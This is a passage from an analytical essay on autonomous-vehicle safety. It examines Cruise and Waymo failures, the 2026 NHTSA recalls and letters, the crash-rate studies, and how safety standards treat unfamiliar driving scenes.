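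Asking a person for confirmation may have been sensible for each vehicle alone, but a power cut puts every vehicle in the area in an unusual situation at once. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 vehicles each ask once an hour at unrelated times, about 17 requests arrive per minute and hardly any vehicles wait. If 600 vehicles ask within the same minute, the last ones wait about four minutes, with other traffic stuck behind them. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is hard to arrange if the system handles each one separately.

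Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction seems less clear, because the software generated the requests that the operation couldn't handle. Waymo is addressing both the operation and the software by revising its emergency procedures and giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

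The second remedy pools evidence from many vehicles without making them wait longer. One dark signal could be a broken lamp or a perception error, but if 50 vehicles detect dark signals in the same district, a power cut is by far the most likely explanation. Combining their reports can establish the cause for all of the vehicles, whereas handling them as 50 separate requests would overload a remote centre.

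### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman after a human-driven car had thrown her into its path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | What the software detected or did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane | Predicted that she would be clear in time, and kept accelerating |
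| −4.8 | She had reached the next lane, where the Nissan was approaching | Predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but made no allowance for one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her | Recorded the collision on camera, but lost steady track of her within a second |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead | Did not brake |
| −0.25 | She was directly in front of the robotaxi | Detected "occupied space" and sent steering and braking commands |
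| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour, then ran over her | Classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi came to a halt | Prepared to pull over |
| 1.83 | It moved off again, with the woman underneath | Accelerated to as much as 7.7 miles per hour |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) | Had entered a degraded mode because a wheel was slipping |

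The robotaxi moved off because its designers wanted it to clear the traffic lane after certain collisions and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

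Cruise's remote staff connected to the robotaxi within 5 seconds of the impact, but they couldn't prevent the dragging because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. According to notes cited in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, one operator saw the woman on the bonnet, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

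An earlier warning would have left time for a response. When the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi was travelling at about 7.9 m/s and was roughly 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², it needed about 9 metres to stop, so it could have waited another second before responding and still stopped in time. Nobody has published a novelty score for the scene, so it is unknown whether one would have raised an alarm. A rule to slow down when a pedestrian and a car are on converging paths would have worked without a novelty score, since the software had already predicted both paths.

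After the impact, the safe response was to stay put. Cruise recalled its software and said that the updated vehicle "would have remained stationary". The quote appears in *ODI Resume* (2025), the document closing the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. He also favours a short wait for remote assistance. Staying still requires much less of the perception system than pulling over does, but some vehicles will block a lane after a harmless bump. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its vehicles move off so quickly.

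### Whether caution is always available

A rule of "stop and wait for a person" would probably have kept the woman in the Cruise crash from being dragged, but a similar rule helped to jam traffic in San Francisco two years later. A novelty score indicates only that something about the situation is unusual, and a vehicle needs to know what is unusual to choose between staying, moving aside and driving on.

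Stopping has caused trouble elsewhere. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction halted at least 100 robotaxis in the road in Wuhan. It also cites records of dozens of injuries among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, including whiplash, for which sudden braking was the most common cause. In July 2026, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

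The harm from a single blockage can be hard to judge. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a stationary Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance, which reversed and took another route, according to Futurism. Legal Reader reports that police who had trained for this moved the robotaxi "without much delay". News reports of needless stops also give a one-sided picture, because cautious stops that prevent crashes usually go unrecorded.

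A weaker version of the claim holds despite these cases. A vehicle can nearly always slow down somewhat before it knows what is wrong. At city speeds, this has little downside and gives the vehicle time to gather more evidence. On a fast road, even slowing down needs care because of the traffic behind. Stopping requires stronger evidence, and pulling over requires a reliable picture of the surroundings, which the vehicle may not have when the match is poor.

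The strength of evidence needed for a stop depends on a real fleet's values of p, B and C, which outsiders can't calculate. May Mobility treats the frequency of its remote sessions as confidential. Waymo also gave Markey no figure and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to understanding how well its system performs.

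## What road failures and safety rules say about the dispute

When a manufacturer in the United States finds a safety defect, it must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect and the events behind it. Several of the 2026 reports concern robotaxis in scenes that look unusual. For each, we can ask whether the scene was unfamiliar to the vehicle or the vehicle mishandled something familiar.

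The filings contain no novelty scores, and the companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer how familiar a scene was from two clues. One is how often such scenes occur where the company drives. The other is whether the software correctly identified what was in front of it, since a perception component that detects floodwater was presumably trained on pictures of it. Neither clue is conclusive, because a common scene can be missing from the training data, and a planner may have been trained on few examples of a hazard that perception detects well.

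### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time.

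At least for perception, this looks like a familiar hazard that the vehicle mishandled. A novelty score would have added little, because the software already had a more specific warning. But the planner may have been trained on few examples of floods on fast roads. The filing limits the defect to those roads, which suggests that the vehicles responded differently on slower streets, but its field for the cause is blank.

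The case also shows that slowing down in response to a warning is not always enough, because the vehicle slowed and still drove into the water.

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the ODD without changing how the software judges floods. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles from driving when and where fast roads had a raised risk of flooding. This works without measuring similarity to the training data, but it also keeps vehicles off roads that turn out to be dry. In its reply, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development, and it required Waymo to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

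### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in April and May in which Waymo's vehicles drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

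The "and/or" makes the Bay Area events impossible to classify. If the software failed to recognise the zone, the scene may have been a poor match to its training data. If it recognised the zone but gave more weight to avoiding something else, it mishandled a scene it had perceived correctly. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger said that in one of the May incidents there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the vehicle sped up. His account suggests that a person could see something was wrong, but it can't show what the software detected.

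In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the vehicle when it detects that it might be in one. Slowing down this way resembles what supporters of trust by similarity want, which is for a vehicle to become more cautious the more its surroundings differ from its training data. However, the update responds to signs of one known hazard rather than to unfamiliar surroundings in general.

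The problem returned in the autumn. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which summarises the new filing, 26E086000, reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The last three happened despite a restriction on freeway driving that Waymo had introduced on 6 November to prevent such events, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

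The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed these events to "unusual circumstances". Eleven events in 40 days may well be rare compared with the number of freeway trips. But the company must have known about closed lanes, because it had recalled its vehicles over them five months earlier. The closures may still have differed from the networks' training data, for instance if each combined cones, patrol cars and works vehicles in a new way. Trust by match depends on that similarity, which no public document describes.

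In one autumn event, a Waymo vehicle tried to get past a rolling roadblock and briefly used the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Police cars and flashing lights are common, but this use of them is probably rare in the training recordings, so the scene resembles the semantic anomalies that Elhafsi and colleagues studied. Hogan was confused by his first rolling roadblock but stayed behind it. A fixed rule against overtaking a police car with its lights on would have kept the Waymo vehicle behind it as well, without a novelty score or a language model.

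In mid-November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones and called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country. Like the flood remedy, the ban shrinks the ODD. The department could impose it without determining whether the vehicles had failed to recognise the zones or had recognised them and driven in anyway.

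### The officer's signal in Austin

The second November recall, 26E087000, followed a crash on 8 May. According to Waymo's account, as retold by TecnoAndroid and Tiền Phong, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one signalled an approaching Waymo vehicle to stop. It stopped completely at the line. While it waited, cross traffic hid the officer from its sensors. Once that traffic had gone, the junction looked clear, and the vehicle moved off although nobody had waved it on. It then collided with a car that came out from behind an obstruction.

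Waymo had sent NHTSA a crash report in May that probably describes the same event, although the public copy omits the day. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) reproduces the crash report. The crash happened in Austin at 10:01 on a cloudy morning. An officer had directed the other car into the junction, and the Waymo vehicle slowed to yield but didn't avoid a collision. The report gives the Waymo vehicle's speed as 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing.

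According to a later account in Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its system did not fully maintain a traffic controller's command while the controller was temporarily out of sight. The May report mentions neither the signal to stop nor the hidden officer, so someone who had read only that might reasonably have concluded instead that the vehicle never understood what the officers were doing, and blamed an unfamiliar scene. Fuller accounts might change the explanation of the freeway events just as much.

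When the vehicle moved, its cameras may have shown an ordinary junction with no cross traffic. A novelty score computed from that view could easily have been low, though parked police cars or a second officer might have raised it. Nobody has published such a score. According to Waymo's entry in the crash report, the vehicle was also inside its operational design domain (ODD), so an ODD monitor would not have intervened.

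As with the pedestrian behind the van, the right response to the same view could be either to drive or to wait. Here, though, the sensors had recorded the difference a few seconds earlier, so memory was enough to determine which was right. A novelty score for the whole sequence might have helped, because recordings in which an officer stops the car and then disappears from view are probably scarce. A more direct remedy is a rule that a command to stop stays in force until someone withdraws it. Engineers can write and test such a rule without training data, although it still depends on perception to recognise the command. The engineers also have to decide when the command lapses, since an officer may leave without withdrawing it.

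A general outside check like RSS would not have replaced this rule, because such a check depends on who has the right of way. The officer decided that, and the software no longer had this information once it had dropped the officer's command.

Waymo completed an update for hand signals on 6 November and says it knows of no other collision with this cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a partly similar problem with school buses, in which Waymo's vehicles stopped for a bus and then set off again before it had switched off its red lights or retracted its stop arm. With the school buses, the reason to keep waiting was normally still in view. School buses are also a daily sight in American cities, so this is the clearest example of the vehicles mishandling a familiar situation.

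More than 3,000 vehicles received a software fix for this in late 2025, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

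### NHTSA's letter on "edge cases"

Companies often describe failures like these as edge cases, which Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* defines as situations so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for them. The article's example is the evening of 4 July 2026 in San Francisco, when robotaxis blocked junctions after a fireworks show and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. Crowds and fireworks are predictable on that date, even if an exploding firework is a strange object to find in the road.

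On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He complained, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency." The letter is a public call to action and not a binding rule, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that the agency wanted solutions by the end of July.

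Emergency scenes that are rare for one driver can be common for a large fleet. If a vehicle meets one every 10,000 miles, many human drivers would see about one a year, but Waymo's fleet, which drives over four million miles a week, would meet about 400 a week. A company with a fleet that size could collect thousands of recordings in a few months.

This weakens novelty as an excuse. If a fleet regularly meets a kind of scene that its training data lack, the developer had the chance to fill the gap. The letter isn't evidence against novelty scores as a technical tool, because a scene that is common on the road can still score as novel if the recordings lack it. A developer could even use the scores to find the emergency scenes missing from its recordings. But in NHTSA's view, a high score doesn't end the developer's responsibility.

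Zoox's recall in July concerned one of the hazards on NHTSA's list. Engadget reports that the company recalled over a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. The failure suggests a gap in perception, and perhaps in the training data. But Engadget also attributes it to a "software glitch", which could describe many kinds of fault, so this brief account isn't enough to classify the failure.

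### What the crash record can show

Defenders of these vehicles can reply that they crash much less often than people do. Press reports say Waymo's vehicles have 65% or 68% fewer crashes. The 65% is Engadget's rough figure for last year. Both figures appear to come from an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which reports 68% fewer crashes for 2021 to 2024.

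Companies had to report even trivial contacts during those years, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, along with doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same cities. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers is 60% to 75%.

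IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

This is good evidence about ordinary city driving. It also limits how much total harm unusual scenes can have caused, because the vehicles had only 64 crashes of this kind in those 50 million miles. But the average is much weaker evidence of the risk in each unusual scene. Suppose one mile in 1,000 was unusual, or 50,000 miles in total. At the human average, those miles would produce about 0.2 crashes. If Waymo's vehicles crashed at ten times that rate there, they would have about two crashes, and removing both would improve the overall reduction by only one percentage point. If all 64 crashes had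 happened in the unusual miles, the vehicles would have crashed about once every 780 miles there, and the published average would be the same.

Types of crash with few cases are hard to interpret even when the study counts them separately. Waymo's vehicles had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. The vehicles had no fatal crashes. Human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

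Most of the 2026 failures would also not appear in these numbers, because the study excludes freeways, where all the closed-lane events happened, and a blocked ambulance or an illegally passed school bus isn't a crash. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA similarly objects that a good average can hide serious failures in unusual situations. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a service "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

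Recall filings list failures but not how often the vehicles handled the same kind of scene well. Waymo has reported 24 cases in which its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones. That would be a low rate if they passed 100,000 closures correctly in the same months, but an alarming one if they passed 500. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, but those figures would still not show how many closures or emergency scenes the vehicles encountered.

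### What the safety rules require

Five existing or planned sets of rules are relevant to the question. Four have a published text or draft, and none of those four requires a vehicle to compare each scene with its training data before acting.

| Rules | Match to the training data | Match to the ODD | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Not required | Helps define which scenarios to analyse | Published in 2022, voluntary |
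| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developers must justify their data; no set novelty score on the road | Requirements for the data follow from the intended conditions | Published in 2024, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | The safety argument must cover training data; no set measure | The safety argument must cover leaving the ODD | Third edition 2023, voluntary |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not required | The vehicle must recognise the limits of its ODD and respond | Draft approved in January 2026 and sent for a vote in June |
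| NHTSA's performance standards | Not settled | Not settled | In development |

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

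"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, not out-of-distribution for a network. Before 8 May, the officer hidden by traffic was probably an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo, even if its recordings included many clear junctions. A closed freeway lane was a known hazardous scenario by October, even if the arrangement of cones was new to the network. A novelty score can help developers search for unknown scenarios, but it would probably miss those that look ordinary.

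NHTSA's phrase "functional insufficiency" is also a technical term in ISO 21448, though Morrison may not have meant it that way. The term covers both incomplete specifications and components that perform too poorly. Dropping an officer's command when the officer disappears looks like a gap in the specification, and failing to identify smoke looks like poor performance. More training data could fix the smoke problem but wouldn't necessarily fix the dropped command, because the software may have had no way to retain it.

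ISO/PAS 8800 applies this kind of analysis to AI components and comes closest to the concerns behind trust by match. Developers work out what the training and test data must contain for the conditions in which the component will operate, then show that the data meet those requirements. For a vehicle that will drive in fog, they need enough suitable recordings of fog. They do most of this work before release, to check that the data resemble the road, whereas a novelty score measures how much a single scene differs from the training data. The document also covers monitoring in service, which could use a novelty score. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO must eventually make a full standard or withdraw.

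UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists topics the argument must address but does not prescribe a design, so a company could base its case on novelty scores, failure predictors, outside checks or broad training. A company that chose novelty scores would need evidence that they catch dangerous situations in its own vehicles, which is hard to provide given results like those for VAD. UL 4600 also calls for measurements during service that show when an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. The share of closed lanes that vehicles wrongly enter would be a good measurement, and the recall filings do not give it.

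The draft UN regulation combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests, and reporting from vehicles in service. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, with no allowance for gaps in the training data. If an officer stops a careful driver and a lorry then hides the officer, the driver keeps waiting, even if this has never happened to them before. Regulations under the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules enter into force roughly half a year after adoption, and the United States is not a party to that agreement.

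American rules currently depend mostly on recalls after something has gone wrong. According to Streetsblog USA, NHTSA said in July that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. On 31 July, the agency published a notice summarising its recent work on automated vehicles and asked for comments on interim guidance about exemptions for commercial deployment. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days after a request from an industry group.

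The Streetsblog article proposes that manufacturers identify road conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each, including when its confidence drops. One such test could have an officer at a junction stop the vehicle, and then have a lorry drive between the officer and the vehicle. This test would have exposed the Austin failure, but only if someone had thought to include the lorry. For conditions that nobody has listed, the manufacturer would still have to show that the vehicle's confidence drops when it should.
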